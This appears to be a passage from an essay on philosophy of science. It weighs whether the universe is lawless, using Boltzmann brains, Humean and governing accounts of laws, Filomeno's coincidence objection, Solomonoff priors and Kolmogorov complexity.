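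In the extreme case, the fluctuation is a single brain. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a *Boltzmann brain* as matter that randomly assembles for a moment into an exact human brain with false memories. According to some cosmological models, such brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers over all of time. The argument that we are probably Boltzmann brains assumes that all microscopic states that fit our present data are equally probable, which is similar to Calude and Svozil's assumption. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) explains that if these states are equally probable, our records are more likely to result from a fluctuation than to be traces of a real past.

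The physicist Sean Carroll calls the conclusion that one is a Boltzmann brain cognitively unstable, because a person who reaches it must also distrust her memories of the physics that led her there. Some physicists see this instability as a reason to reject any cosmological model that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains.

The claim that the universe is random has the same weakness. Calude and colleagues support it with quantum experiments, chaos theory and cosmology. In a random universe, the records of this research would be accidents of one stretch of the sequence and give no information about the rest. The theorems about random sequences would still hold, since anyone can check their proofs, but they do not show that the universe is such a sequence.

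### Laws as summaries

One can reject the coin hypothesis and still believe that nothing makes the universe orderly. On the *Humean* account, laws only summarize what happens. The account is named after David Hume, whose *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) is the original source of the problem of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. In Frank Ramsey and David Lewis's version, the laws of nature belong to the true description of the universe's whole history that best combines simplicity with strength, meaning how much of the history it covers.

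For example, consider a history with a 0 in every even position and the result of a coin toss in every odd one. A list of all the bits is strong but not simple, while "some bits are 0" is simple but weak. The best summary is probably that even bits are 0 and half of the odd bits are 1. On the Humean account, this is a law even though nothing forces the even bits to be 0.

Calude and Svozil say that they study laws in a "Humean spirit", but their position differs from the Humean one. A Humean law covers the entire history of the universe, including the future, so if the sun rises every day until it burns out, that regularity has no exceptions. In Calude and Svozil's universe, no summary of the ordered stretch we live in holds for the whole history.

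Critics of the Humean account object that it makes the order of the universe an enormous coincidence. Filomeno defends this objection in *Are non-accidental regularities a cosmic coincidence?* by modeling a history as N bits. Almost all of the 2^N possible histories are nearly incompressible. If every history is equally probable and nothing makes events orderly, a history as regular as ours is extremely unlikely. The philosopher John Foster said of gravity that it would be "quite literally incredible" for bodies to have behaved so consistently by accident. Galen Strawson compared the Humean universe to a screen of random pixels that happens to show an entire film. If laws govern events, however, they explain the order.

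Calude and Svozil infer from the count of sequences that the order is spurious, while Filomeno infers from the same count that the order needs an explanation.

The disagreement with the Humean is mainly about whether to assign equal probabilities to all possible histories. Critics argue that knowing nothing about the histories does not justify doing so, and that it would be better to suspend judgement. Filomeno replies that Humeans cannot easily object, because they hold that every rearrangement of events is a possible history and that nothing gives any history a chance of occurring, so they have no reason to favour one over another. On this view, the probabilities are degrees of belief, and Richard Pettigrew has shown that equal degrees of belief minimise a person's worst-case inaccuracy.

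A person with equal degrees of belief in all histories could not learn from experience, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. Filomeno sets this problem aside because the objection concerns what to believe before seeing any evidence. But a Humean who expects the sun to rise tomorrow cannot have started with equal degrees of belief. If she started with more confidence in orderly histories, the order of the universe need not astonish her.

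Solomonoff's weights, which are based on program length, are one alternative to giving every possible history the same probability. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that equal probabilities put nearly all the weight on nearly random possibilities, while Solomonoff's weights favour structured ones without preferring a particular kind of structure. If a 50-bit program prints a million zeros, that history has a weight of at least 2^-50, compared with 2^-1,000,000 under equal probabilities.

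The Humean still has to justify her preference for short programs, and appealing to their past success would be circular, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any set of probabilities amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose favouring methods that people can find and use with the information they have, since nobody can follow a method that requires knowing the answer in advance.

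Believers in governing laws also need a reason to expect simple, lasting laws. A law that governs until midnight and then stops explains the past just as well as one that never stops, and there are far more complicated possible laws than simple ones. The coincidence objection is a problem for Humeans who accept equal probabilities, but it supports governing laws less than Filomeno suggests.

### What a law has to save

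In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined someone scattering ink dots on paper at random. He pointed out that a mathematician could always find a curve that passes through all the dots in the order the pen made them. Any arrangement therefore follows some rule, but people regard it as irregular when the rule is very complicated. For example, a polynomial through the heights of a thousand dots generally needs a thousand coefficients. Chaitin sees this passage as an early form of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, that a law must be simpler than the data it covers.

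A lawless universe could be defined as one whose history cannot be printed by any program much shorter than the history itself. It cannot be defined as one that follows no rule, because a program can print any finite history by containing a copy of it. The part of the universe that people have observed is not lawless under the first definition, since a program less than a tenth as long as the list of Mars's positions can print that list.

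A universe can also be lawful in some respects and not in others. If quantum outcomes are incompressible, Calude and colleagues are right that the universe contains irreducible disorder, but quantum laws still hold for every measurement. The laws hold whether they assign probabilities to single events or, as Barrett and Chen propose, constrain the universe's whole history.

If the universe is infinite, "lawless" can mean that its history is Martin-Löf random, which is what Calude and colleagues have in mind. A fair coin would be a good model of such a universe, which would still obey statistical laws. Among its first 10^82 bits, the share of ones would almost certainly be within 10^-40 of one half. Physicists have not tested any law of nature to that precision. An insurer who promised to pay one dollar for each 1 among a million of these bits could not predict which bits would be 1s, but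 she could be more than 99.99 percent sure of paying between 498,000 and 502,000 dollars.
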